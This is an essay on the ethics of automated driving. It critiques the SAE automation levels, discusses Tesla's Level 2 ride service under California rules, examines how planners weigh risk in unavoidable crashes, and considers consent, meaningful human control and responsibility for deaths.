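This criticism of J3016 is about half right. Shneiderman summarises Level 5 as "full autonomy", a term SAE avoids. The levels divide up only the driving task, where more automation mostly does mean less human control, since a person who isn't steering has given up control of the steering. Other kinds of authority can vary within a level. SAE recognises this by defining dual-mode and dedicated vehicles separately, but Level 5 covers both.

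### Schemes built around the person

Other alternatives begin with what the person has to do. *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (Warg, Thorsén and colleagues, 2023) compares three of them. Mobileye classifies systems by whether the driver's eyes must be on the road and hands on the wheel, whether there is a driver at all, and whether the car must be able to make itself safe. The safety engineer Philip Koopman uses four operating modes, which he and the law professor William Widen connect to liability. Zenseact, a driving-software company, separates supervised from unsupervised functions.

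On those descriptions, familiar examples would fall roughly as follows:

| Example | SAE | Mobileye | Koopman | Zenseact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control with lane centring, hands on the wheel | 2 | Eyes-on, hands-on | Supervised automation | Supervised |
| General Motors' Super Cruise | 2 | Eyes-on, hands-off | Supervised automation | Supervised |
| Traffic-jam feature that sometimes needs a person for safety | 3 | No clear place | No clear place | Unsupervised |
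| Prototype robotaxi with a test driver | 4 | Eyes-on, hands-off | Vehicle testing | Supervised |
| Robotaxi with no driver | 4 | No driver | Autonomous operation | Unsupervised |
| Level 5 car driving itself | 5 | No driver | Autonomous operation | Unsupervised |

These schemes improve most on SAE's in how they describe prototypes. The Level 4 label doesn't show that the person in the driver's seat of a prototype has to watch the road constantly. Koopman's "vehicle testing" category makes clear both that duty and the risk that the car may behave dangerously. It would have better described the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg.

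Koopman would also restrict supervised automation to lane keeping and speed control on highways, because he thinks ordinary drivers can't safely supervise a car that turns at junctions. His scheme is therefore partly a recommendation about what companies should build, which SAE says J3016 is not.

None of the three schemes separates Level 4 from Level 5, because their questions are about the person's role, which is the same at both. They also can't distinguish a shuttle on an enclosed track from a robotaxi that can drive throughout a city, so they would need a statement of the operating domain, just as SAE's levels do. Warg and colleagues note that none of the three is as widely accepted as the SAE levels.

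### Tesla's Level 2 taxis in California

The choice of label has practical consequences in California, where Tesla sells rides in cars with a human driver. Tesla (2025) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses such services, that all the cars used its Level 2 system, FSD (Supervised). It said it had completed more than 40,000 rides since July 2025, with the system on for at least part of almost every ride.

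A draft of CPUC's *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Establish Policies, Processes, and Rules* explains why Tesla's service falls outside California's autonomous-vehicle programme. The state treats vehicles as autonomous only from Level 3 up, so a Level 2 car can't get the motor vehicle department's autonomous-vehicle permit, which the CPUC requires before it issues its own. Pat Tsen, a CPUC official quoted by Electrek, said Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" in the state and holds the type of permit a limousine company gets. The state still treated Tesla's service as chauffeured in December 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026).

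CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies in the programme to report incidents, stoppages and collisions. Tesla's Californian service is exempt, though it reports some crashes to NHTSA and had reported three by October 2025. In one, a passenger opened a door into a cyclist's path, and in the other two, someone hit the Tesla from behind. The classification also let Tesla serve San Jose's airport with only the airport's permission, when the CPUC barred some driverless services from airports.

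If Tesla's drivers supervise as the company says they do, Level 2 is the right label under J3016. But the CPUC's programme also covers autonomous vehicles with a safety driver. One company could be testing a Level 4 car while another offers a supervised Level 2 ride on the same street. Both drivers would be doing the same job, but only the first company would have to report its stoppages to the CPUC. The difference comes from SAE's rule that a level reflects what the maker intends.

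The state instead defines an autonomous vehicle by its capability. According to CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed ruling, such a vehicle has technology that can drive without a person's active physical control or monitoring. In its February comments, Tesla (2026) agreed that Level 2 cars should stay outside the programme and noted that it had run an autonomous service in Austin since June 2025. The Austin service is a good reason for regulators to test what Tesla's Californian cars can do rather than rely on the label, though it doesn't prove that those cars could drive unsupervised.

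### The standard or its misuse?

Tesla's 2025 comments clearly misuse the SAE levels. The CPUC had asked whether drivers should need a passenger's consent before switching on a Level 2 system. Tesla objected that the SAE definition leaves that decision to the driver, so a consent rule would be "antithetical" to how Level 2 works. But J3016 only describes how the driver and the system divide the work, which is no reason for a regulator not to let passengers refuse. Tesla itself accepts that if a passenger asks at the start of a ride for the driver to drive manually, the driver should respect that request.

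Much of the human-factors criticism is also about misuse of the levels, because SAE never promised in J3016 that a Level 2 driver could stay attentive. Complaints about missing operating domains are about misuse too. SAE is more responsible for leaving remote help out of the levels and for making a label depend on intentions that outsiders can't check.

SAE is partly to blame for people reading the levels as a ranking. It says they are not one, but it numbered them from 0 to 5 and named the top four "partial", "conditional", "high" and "full". As Canellas and Haga point out, the names describe only what the automation does. Readers have to look up the definitions to find out what is left for the person to do.

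## How is the outcome decided when a crash cannot be avoided?

In a sudden emergency, a human driver mostly brakes by reflex. At both Level 4 and Level 5, an automated driving system compares possible paths and follows the one with the best score. The scoring reflects choices people made, or driving they recorded, long before the trip. This matters most in an unavoidable crash, where every available manoeuvre carries a serious risk of harm to someone.

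### What a human driver does

The National Academies' *Diagnostic Assessment and Countermeasure Selection* (2024) divides a driver's response into four stages: detecting an object, identifying it as a hazard, deciding what to do and starting to act. Together these usually take 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. Deciding takes up little of that time. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* gives an average of 0.45 seconds for recognising the need to act and choosing a response, such as braking or steering. Even very slow drivers need only about 0.58 seconds.

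According to research cited in *Interaction of oculomotor and manual behavior*, drivers often brake even where steering might work better. Those who steer tend to swerve in the direction the obstacle is moving. A driver who was comparing outcomes would be unlikely to steer towards where a pedestrian is heading.

Crash researchers long worked with standard reaction times. Green's 2000 review put them at 0.7 to 0.75 seconds for an event the driver fully expects, 1.25 seconds for a common one such as brake lights ahead, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise. In *A farewell to brake reaction times?* (2016), Markkula, Engström and colleagues tested that approach against recordings of 116 real rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes. Drivers typically began to brake less than a second after the vehicle in front started to grow fast enough in their field of view, and sooner when the danger was more urgent.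 Part of the traditional 1.5 seconds therefore seems to depend on when the researcher starts timing. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) adds that real traffic often has no clear moment to start from.

A fast response to a growing image looks much more like a reflex than a moral judgement, though the recordings can't show what the drivers were thinking. People can choose between victims when an experimenter sets up the choice. In *Response*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018) defend their use of virtual reality to study such decisions, including under time pressure. But a volunteer who faces one staged dilemma after another is better prepared than a driver who suddenly finds a child in the road. Some real emergencies do unfold slowly, and a driver whose brakes fail at the top of a long hill may have plenty of time to think.

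Reaction time also affects whether a crash is unavoidable in the first place. The stopping distance is the distance covered before braking starts plus the distance covered while braking:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and braking at 8 m/s² stops about 12 metres after the brakes are applied. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds travels another 21 metres before braking, so the car stops after about 33 metres. An automated system that reacts in 0.3 seconds, an assumed figure, stops the car after about 16 metres.

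If a child steps out 20 metres ahead, the automated car stops with nearly four metres to spare, while the human driver hits the child at 50 km/h before braking. A driver who reacts in one second hits the child at about 35 km/h. If the child steps out ten metres ahead, the automated car can't stop in time either and hits the child at about 36 km/h.

Waymo's Santa Monica crash is a real example. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a nine-year-old girl who got out of a car in a queue and quickly crossed the road between it and a large SUV. Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14 mph.

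The human figure comes from Waymo's own model, which puts the driver in the same situation. A careful driver might already have been going more slowly. NHTSA (2026) noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, and the car had left a 15 mph zone about 40 feet earlier. But many drivers would have been going faster, since the limit at the crash site was 25 mph. The choice of speed before the girl appeared probably affected her injuries more than any choice made afterwards.

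### How an automated driving system picks a path

Suppose a car is about to pass a cyclist when a van pulls out on the other side. The system predicts where the cyclist and the van might go over the next few seconds and how likely each movement is. It then generates many candidate paths, each with its own steering and speed, and scores them on collision risk and other factors, such as delay and discomfort. The car starts along the path with the best score. The system repeats this many times a second, so a car that began by braking may steer a moment later if a gap opens.

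Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* stresses that an automated driving system works one step at a time, from probabilities and incomplete knowledge. The system has no separate crash mode. In an emergency, it may score its options the same way it did a minute earlier to determine how much room to leave a cyclist.

Engineers used to write much of the driving code by hand, but they increasingly train neural networks on recorded driving. In end-to-end training, they adjust the whole chain from sensors to driving decisions together. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that the network predicts what the driver in a recording did next, and the training process uses any error to correct every part of the chain. Nobody has to write down how much a cyclist's safety counts against a passenger's. The network acquires some ranking from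 the examples, but engineers can't look it up as they could a number in hand-written code.

Tesla switched to this method partly for that reason. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the older, modular code was easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult". In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he says that cars constantly face "mini-trolley problems" and that a network trained on human driving learns what humans value. One of his examples is whether to briefly enter an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle.

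A network could plausibly learn to handle puddles by imitating human drivers, because recordings of ordinary driving contain many puddles. But the recordings contain very few unavoidable crashes, and the drivers in those were probably braking by reflex, so the network can learn little from them about whom to protect. Engineers can add simulated emergencies, but then they have to decide which outcomes count as better.

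Waymo also trains its networks end to end but divides the work among three parts. One locates objects quickly and precisely, a slower one interprets the whole scene, and the third uses both to choose an action. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that a separate safety system checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, because decisions in a purely end-to-end system are hard to understand. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice-president, made a similar case in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), saying that even the best models hallucinate and that there is no way to "refresh" a moving car when they do.

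Waymo has a commercial reason to criticise its rivals' designs, but the extra check is an advantage when a safe path exists. It helps less when a crash cannot be avoided, because every path then risks a collision. Rejecting the dangerous paths would leave none, so the system still has to rank them.

### Why the scoring contains a value choice

Suppose a car has only two paths left, with these risks of death:

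| | Passenger | Cyclist | Total | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 2% | 6% | 8% | 6% |
| Path B | 5% | 5% | 10% | 5% |

A planner that minimises total risk takes path A, which has fewer expected deaths, while one that minimises the highest individual risk takes path B, which lowers the cyclist's risk slightly but raises the passenger's. Better sensors wouldn't remove this difference, because both planners use the same numbers from the table.

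An engineer can combine the two rules by multiplying the highest individual risk by a weight, *w*, and adding the result to the total risk. Path A then scores 8 + 6*w* and path B scores 10 + 5*w*. The car takes the path with the lower score, which is A if *w* is below 2 and B if it is above 2. Somebody has to choose *w*, because leaving it out is the same as setting it to zero.

### Planners built to share risk fairly

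In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) made these weights explicit. They defined risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. They estimated harm from American crash data, using the speeds and masses of both parties, the angle of the collision and the point of impact. Because of the difference in mass, if a 1,900 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist undergoes 95% of the change in speed and the car 5%. The model leaves out age, gender and other personal traits, in line with the advice of ethics committees and the law in many countries.

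The planner combines five principles:

- **Maximum acceptable risk.** The car may take a path above a set risk limit only if no path below it is available.
- **Overall risk.** The planner favours a low average risk across all road users.
- **Equal treatment.** It penalises large differences between people's risks.
- **Priority for the worst-off.** It penalises the worst injury anyone could suffer, however unlikely.
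- **Responsibility.** It gives less weight to risks borne by those who created them, for example by breaking a traffic rule, but never ignores those people entirely.

The planner rules out paths that exceed the limit and scores the rest with a weighted sum of the other four principles. In normal driving, the score also includes comfort and progress. When no acceptable path is left, the planner drops both and compares paths by risk alone.

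Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios with equal weights. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that considered only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Both planners that considered risk lowered it for everyone. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical one left the car with a similar risk but greatly reduced the highest risks to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. There were few simulated crashes, and the benefit for pedestrians and cyclists was less clear in the harm they caused. The team left the responsibility principle out of the test because the other road users in the simulations didn't react to the car.

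The principles can also conflict, which Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) mention among the published objections to the planner in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*. If the planner used only average risk and equal treatment, with equal weights, path A would score 8 (an average of 4 plus a difference of 4) and path B would score 5. A path C that gave both people a 6% risk would score 6, so the planner would rank it above path A, although it triples the passenger's risk and doesn't help the cyclist. The other principles might prevent that in practice, but the example shows why equal weights aren't neutral. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the final weights to public agreement and further research.

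In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) built similar principles into a system that learns by trial and error in a simulator, using traffic that Waymo recorded in six American cities. Dangerous moments were rare in the data, so the researchers had to make the system revisit them more often. They reported that the system posed less risk than the methods they compared it with and drove no worse.

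Li and Okhrin's training scores also contain value choices. The system earned 25 points for arriving and lost 10 for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. They surely don't think leaving the road is as bad as hitting a pedestrian, and a separate risk limit also shaped what the system learned. But someone has to set numbers like these to train a learned planner.

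Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that earlier planners, including Geisslinger's, assess everyone's risk from the automated car's point of view. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may calculate that the manoeuvre is safe, but the other driver can't predict it and might swerve. In 683 simulated scenarios, they compared a planner based only on the car's view of the risk with one that gave equal weight to other road users' views. The second increased the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk for each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. A fully altruistic version did worst overall because it put too much risk on the car. The researchers had to assign by hand how well other people could predict the car, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real roads.

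*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) also considers people who aren't on the road, such as policymakers, whose priorities may differ from those of drivers and cyclists.

### The trolley problem and its critics

Public debate about unavoidable crashes usually starts from the trolley problem, which goes back to a 1967 paper by the philosopher Philippa Foot. In the familiar version, a runaway tram is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. The textbook chapter *Social Impact* explains that philosophers use such cases to study, among other things, whether causing a death is worse than allowing one. In the driverless version, a car must either hit five pedestrians or swerve and hit one.

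Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) that the trolley problem is a weak comparison for these crashes. The person at the switch decides alone and on the spot, but many people plan a car's responses in advance. Trolley cases also ignore who created the danger and who is legally responsible, and a carmaker can't ignore either. They also specify exactly who will die, while the outcomes of a real crash can only be estimated as probabilities.

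In *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), Johannes Himmelreich doubts that cars will often face a choice between victims, because a car that has lost too much control to avoid a crash will rarely have enough left to choose whom it hits. He would rather study mundane situations, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view or turning across oncoming traffic. The Santa Monica crash supports his view, since it did not resemble a choice between victims. The ethical question it raises is how fast to drive past a line of cars outside a school.

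In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020), Geoff Keeling argues that trolley cases don't have to be likely or realistic to be useful. They isolate one moral consideration, much as an experiment holds everything else constant, and the principles they reveal can then inform decisions about risk. Paths A and B work this way. No real system would have such precise numbers, but people could still disagree about whether to minimise the total or protect the person at most risk.

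Keeling is right about that, but people's reactions to trolley cases may not be a good guide to the answer. In *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, Königs (2022) thinks they probably aren't, and advises ethicists to rely on more general moral judgements. The trolley problem can help an engineer notice that a weight exists, but it is much less useful for deciding what its value should be.

### What developers say their cars do

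Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who has worked on the question with Ford, reports that manufacturers generally say they don't program trolley problems and simply program cars to be safe (Stanford HAI, *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, 2023). He considers this answer fair but incomplete, because a car in an unavoidable crash will do something whether or not anyone planned it.

Gerdes and his colleagues at Ford propose a rule based on the duty of care that drivers already owe one another. The car obeys traffic law unless it must break it to avoid a collision. If someone else causes the danger, for example by running a red light, the car does everything it physically can to avoid hitting that person without involving anyone else in the collision. It may cross a double yellow line to avoid a cyclist if the oncoming lane is empty, but it may not swerve into a car that is obeying the law,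 even if the people in that car would probably be hurt less than the cyclist.

Under Gerdes's rule, the car still owes the rule-breaker full care, whereas the responsibility principle in Geisslinger's planner gives the rule-breaker's risk less weight. Gerdes's rule is also easier to explain to the public than a weighted sum, and it doesn't require the car to predict injuries that nobody can predict well. But it gives the clearest answer when somebody is at fault. Gerdes acknowledges that a tree may fall or a sinkhole open, leaving no wrongdoer with whom to "resolve" the conflict. If a tree forces the choice between paths A and B, and neither the passenger nor the cyclist has done anything wrong, the rule doesn't say how to divide the risk between them.

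Ford was using the work to draft requirements for its automated vehicles at the time. Tesla says its approach is to learn values from human driving. Waymo's ten lessons cover sensors, testing and safety checks, but don't include a rule about whom to protect when someone is bound to be hurt.

### Who decides, and when

Tolksdorf and colleagues say that safety, efficiency and ethics are currently balanced mainly by the car's designers, who set limits and weights, choose training scores, or decide which recordings a network learns from. Uber's engineers made such a decision when they built a one-second delay into the emergency braking of the car that killed Elaine Herzberg.

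A company that trains its software on human driving still has a part in the decision, because it chooses which driving the software learns from. Tesla's fleet generates the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, according to Elluswamy, and the company's software selects the most valuable samples. The drivers in those samples influence how other people's cars behave, mostly without knowing it.

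Managers decide when the result is good enough to release. Waymo combines test results with expert judgement before each deployment, and its *Safe to deploy* (2025) announced that the company was publishing its criteria. Outsiders can then dispute the criteria, but Waymo still applies them.

Companies make these choices before the trip, for every car that runs the software. A weight that puts slightly more risk on cyclists therefore affects every cyclist the fleet passes, even if no single crash ever reveals it, whereas a human driver's reflex affects only one crash. Two separate questions are whether moving the decision from drivers to companies wrongs anyone, and how far the law lets companies weigh one life against another.

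Regulators can overrule a company's choice if they notice it. Tesla programmed some of its cars to roll through stop signs at under 5.6 mph when they detected no cars, cyclists or pedestrians nearby. Federal regulators objected that this was unsafe and, in some states, illegal, and Tesla disabled the feature on 53,822 cars with a software update, according to Econlife (2022). A weight in the software that moves one percentage point of risk from a passenger to a cyclist would be harder to notice, because bystanders could not see it the way they can see a car fail to stop. In a learned system, even the company's own engineers might have trouble finding it.

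## Does full automation take away a right to decide about life and death?

Full automation probably doesn't take away a right to decide who lives and who dies, because drivers never had one. People do have some claim to accept danger themselves to spare others, and to expect that whoever controls a car's behaviour can answer for it. Full automation is compatible with both claims but doesn't guarantee that either will be met.

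### Three rights in one claim

In *Would You Trust a Car With No Steering Wheel?*, Yakimchuk puts the objection in everyday terms. As long as a car has a steering wheel, the person behind it can overrule the system and so keeps the final decision. A passenger in Tesla's Cybercab can't overrule the system because the car has no steering wheel.

A philosopher could strengthen the objection by arguing that few decisions matter more than how much danger to accept, or what to do when somebody is about to die. A passenger in a fully automated car can't make these decisions, can't resist the ones the car carries out, and usually doesn't know in advance what they will be. *Dual manipulation of individuals by non-invasive intelligent technologies and its risk governance* makes a similar complaint about preset crash rules, calling them a "pre-adjudication" of people's fate. Dakota Digital Academy's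 *A Duty to Use Autonomous Vehicles* describes a related worry that people who hand decisions to machines become less able to choose for themselves. Proof that automated cars crash less wouldn't settle the matter, because a decision that benefits someone can still wrong her, as when a surgeon successfully operates on a competent adult without her consent.

The objection could refer to any of three rights:

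- **The right to decide about one's own risk.** A person may choose how much danger to accept, and for whose sake.
- **The right to decide about other people's risk.** A driver may choose whom to endanger when the car can't avoid everyone.
- **The right to a human decision.** When a life is at stake, some person should decide, and not a machine.

A pedestrian might want a human to make the decision, but she is unlikely to want the driver to have a right to choose between her life and someone else's.

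### The driver who would sacrifice herself

The philosopher Jason Millar defended the right to decide about one's own risk in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). In his example, the tunnel problem, you are riding in an automated car on a single-lane mountain road. A child runs into the road just before a narrow tunnel and trips, blocking the entrance. The car can hit and kill the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill you.

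For the person in the car, Millar says, this is an end-of-life decision, and doctors leave such decisions to patients. Patients may refuse chemotherapy for cancer, or resuscitation when they are dying. Overriding them would be paternalism, and Millar thinks engineers risk the same paternalism when they decide in advance how the car will respond. A very old driver might always choose to die rather than kill a child, while many other people wouldn't swerve. Millar considers both choices reasonable and thinks the person in the car should be the one to choose.

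Millar has also described the car as a moral proxy, comparable to someone who makes medical decisions on a patient's behalf. The car is a proxy for whoever chose its response. If an engineer chose it, Millar considers this paternalistic, even if the passenger would have made the same choice.

The medical comparison supports only part of this argument. A patient may refuse treatment, but she can't demand a stranger's kidney. In the tunnel, swerving would kill the driver, while driving on would kill the child. The driver's authority over her own life therefore gives her a right to swerve, but driving on needs a different justification. A car that always drove on would deny the old woman a sacrifice she was entitled to make, but one that always swerved would also wrong her, because it would take her life without her consent.

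Millar's other example is an animal lover who would hit the wall to spare a deer. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the transport minister, recommended that cars accept harm to animals whenever this prevents injury to people. If the animal lover is alone in the car, that rule overrides his choice for his own good, which is paternalism in Millar's sense, though most people would probably accept it.

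Human driving protects this right poorly too. Practical Ethics, a University of Oxford blog, points out that an override wouldn't help a passenger who had no time to react. A steering wheel wouldn't help a driver who had no time to react either. An old woman who sincerely intended to swerve would probably just brake.

It is also unclear how many people want to make this sacrifice. *Willingness to take responsibility* surveyed people about conditionally automated cars, telling them in advance which path the car would take. When the car was going to sacrifice the driver to save pedestrians, 88.2% chose to take over. Even when their own intention matched the car's, 77.4% took over. Some of them may have wanted to make the sacrifice themselves, which would support Millar. But self-preservation seems a better explanation, because people relied on the car more when it was going to sacrifice the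 pedestrians. If they had mainly cared about making the decision, they would presumably have taken over just as readily then.

### Does getting in count as consent?

Bus passengers leave life-and-death decisions to the driver, and few people would say the bus company violates their autonomy. A passenger in a Level 5 car could consent in the same way, by getting in.

In medicine, though, consent has to be informed. Developers say little about whom their cars would protect in an unavoidable crash, so passengers accept a general level of risk without knowing how the car would choose. That may be enough for consent, since bus passengers don't know how their driver would react in an emergency either. But the driver can't tell them in advance, whereas a carmaker may have a number for this in its software that it could disclose. Keeping that number secret makes the passenger's consent weaker than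 it needs to be.

Consent also requires a reasonable alternative. The German commission called it ethically questionable to make fully automated transport practically unavoidable if people then had to submit to whatever the technology requires. Choosing a robotaxi shows some consent when people could drive, walk or take a train instead. It would show much less in a town with no other way to get to work.

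Children can't consent. According to Yakimchuk, Dubai doesn't let children under 16 ride in a driverless taxi without an adult. An adult may accept the ordinary risks of travel for a child, but it's doubtful that she may give up the child's life to save a stranger's. If Millar's old woman had her grandson beside her, swerving into the wall would sacrifice him as well as her. The same applies to a friend asleep in the back. The right to decide about one's own risk therefore covers only people who travel alone or with others who agree.

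Millar accepts that asking for the driver's input in every scenario would unreasonably hinder a technology that could reduce crashes, and that some preferences aren't serious enough to warrant it. He wants designers to seek consent in proportion to what is at stake, as doctors do. If it is practical for a car to record the driver's preferences before a trip, doing so would answer much of his complaint.

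### Did drivers ever have a right to choose whom to hit?

Suppose the old woman swerves round the child and hits a man on the pavement. If she had a right to make that choice, the man would have a duty to accept being hit, which hardly anyone believes.

The law usually excuses such a driver, which means that she acted wrongly but doesn't deserve blame, perhaps because she was terrified and had no time to think. A permission would mean that the act wasn't wrong. The German commission draws the same distinction when it says that a driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully but isn't necessarily culpable.

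The German jurist Josef Kohler considered a similar question in 1915. He imagined a driver who could no longer stop but could still steer, and who would kill somebody whichever way the car went. Kohler was certain that the law couldn't punish the driver for steering into one person rather than another. Whether the driver had a right to choose the victim is a separate question.

Society lets drivers make life-and-death decisions because nobody else is there to make them, and it forgives many of the results. This tolerance gives drivers no claim to keep making those decisions once someone else could make them better.

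Full automation changes even less for a pedestrian. She never chose the driver, can't check whether he is drunk, tired or reading a message, and has no say in what he does if his brakes fail. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* (2019) offers a Kantian reason to take her side. It treats such dilemmas as matters of justice, where an action is rightful only if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law. A driver's private preference about whom to spare doesn't meet that standard.

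A carmaker's private preference doesn't meet it either. If drivers never had a right to choose between other people's lives, they couldn't have passed that right on to Waymo or Tesla. The German commission adds that people who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't. This rules out protecting a car's passengers by steering into someone on the pavement, whoever chose the manoeuvre.

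The pedestrian might still object that automation makes her the victim of a crash that no human driver would have caused. The philosopher Patrick Lin illustrated this with American figures. If automated cars halved the country's 32,000 annual road deaths, they might save 20,000 people but kill 4,000 who would otherwise have lived. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, reply that society's decision should be judged by each person's risk at the time it is made. Seat belts and modern windscreens occasionally kill someone, but they were still in that person's interest because, beforehand, they reduced everyone's risk.

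Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin acknowledge that this reply works only if no identifiable group ends up at greater risk. Suppose human drivers in a city kill ten car occupants and ten pedestrians a year, and automated cars would kill four occupants and twelve pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 20 to 16, but each pedestrian's risk would rise by a fifth. People who mostly walk could reasonably object, though to the added danger rather than the lack of a human driver.

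### Must a human make the decision?

The idea of a right to a human decision comes mainly from the debate over autonomous weapons. Some opponents of those weapons, including the Holy See, hold that no machine, however advanced, should ever control whether a person lives or dies.

This argument is often based on dignity. Unlike a human, a machine that kills can't understand what a life is worth, hesitate beforehand or feel remorse afterwards, so its victim is only an entry in a calculation. For *‘That’s just weird’*, Milford, Elger and Shaw (2025) interviewed 46 experts, most of whom had helped develop automated vehicles. Some shared this unease, objecting that cars lack empathy, intuition or a moral compass. The paper also cites an EU statement that human dignity requires meaningful human intervention to be possible in matters that concern human beings.

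The dignity argument is weaker for cars than for weapons that select people to kill, because engineers design cars to avoid hitting anyone. A human driver who brakes by reflex isn't considering the worth of the person ahead either.

Dignity limits the rules that engineers may give a car. Christoph Lütge, a member of the German commission, says in TUM's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving* that a car must not choose between a child and an older person by their age, because human dignity is inviolable. But engineers can build a car that ignores age, while nobody can be sure that a frightened driver would do the same.

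### Meaningful human control

A more careful version of the right doesn't require a human to make each decision at the moment it arises. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that a person can be present and "in the loop" but control very little, like someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. They set two conditions for meaningful human control, adapted from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions.

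**Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons, and to the facts those reasons depend on, even when circumstances change. Their example of a failure is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies very well. Researchers found that it was detecting snow, which was in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf.

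Uber's test car had a similar fault when it killed Elaine Herzberg. Its software was built on the assumption that pedestrians cross at crosswalks, so in effect it used crosswalks to predict whether a person would cross, even though the moral reason to stop is the person, not the crosswalk.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say the reasons can come from designers, legislators or policymakers instead of the passenger. In their view, an automated car should follow society's traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, but possibly not one driver's peculiar interpretation of them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, connect tracking with John Michon's account of driving, which separates planning a trip from handling the car in traffic. Under that division, a car could follow the passenger's reasons about where to go and the public's reasons about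 how to drive. A car that refused to let a drunk passenger take over could still be under meaningful human control.

**Tracing** means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and understands that others may rightly hold them accountable for its effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but her responsibility traces back to her decision to drink before driving.

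The tracing condition requires the same person to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case where nobody meets it, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume the commander is responsible for using it, and the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Uber's programme came close to this. The company relied on an operator to catch the software's mistakes, while the operator behaved as if the software would catch them itself.

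A Level 5 car could meet both conditions with nobody at the wheel. Tracking doesn't have to be perfect, but somebody has to set a threshold for how reliably the car must respond. That threshold is harder to meet at Level 5 than at Level 4. If a Level 4 car can't deal safely with cyclists, people can keep it under control by giving it separate lanes. A Level 5 car has to drive on ordinary roads, so its maker can't rely on separate lanes.

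Tracing may be the harder condition for learned software to meet. If engineers can't find out how a neural network ranks a cyclist's safety against a passenger's, it's unclear whether any of them understands its possible effects well enough. They could still measure its behaviour in simulated crashes and take responsibility for releasing it. If the tests were good, that would probably satisfy the condition, because drivers don't understand their own reflexes in detail either.

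Meaningful human control doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A company could program its cars to protect customers however much this harmed pedestrians. If the cars did this reliably and an executive accepted responsibility, the company would have control but use it badly.

### Who answers for a death?

The responsibility gap is the worry that when an automated system kills someone, nobody deserves the blame. The best-known argument for it, Robert Sparrow's, is about autonomous weapons but carries over easily to cars. The programmers couldn't fully predict what the system would do, the passenger didn't choose the manoeuvre, and punishing the car would be pointless. If this is right, replacing the driver removes the one person who could have been held responsible for the death.

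Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin agree that the passenger isn't to blame unless she had a real chance to prevent the crash. They cite German statistics showing about one injury crash per 1.46 million kilometres driven by car. At an average of 50 km/h, that is more than 29,000 hours, so a person who watched the road for 2,000 hours a year would wait over 14 years for one crash. They argue that it would be a kind of defamation for the state to publicly blame her for missing it.

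They also reject blaming the passenger whose car happens to crash, since everyone who uses automated cars takes a similar risk and she was merely unlucky. Instead, users would share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance. Manufacturers would remain liable for serious defects they knew about, but not so heavily that they stopped developing safer cars.

This would pay victims, but a bereaved family may want more than money. John Danaher calls the remaining problem a retribution gap, in which people want to punish somebody but can't find anyone who deserves it. This gap would surely make a death harder for some families to accept, though one of the experts Milford's team interviewed thought others might find it easier if there were no "face to blame".

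Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, doubts that the responsibility gap exists in ordinary cases. In his view, the car acts in collaboration with the people who start, supervise and update it, not independently, as the argument for the gap assumes. He compares it to a child who carries the gun in a bank robbery under an adult's direction. The adult is responsible even though the child does most of the work. Unpredictability doesn't change this, because someone who knowingly uses a dangerous machine that behaves at random is responsible for the harm it does.

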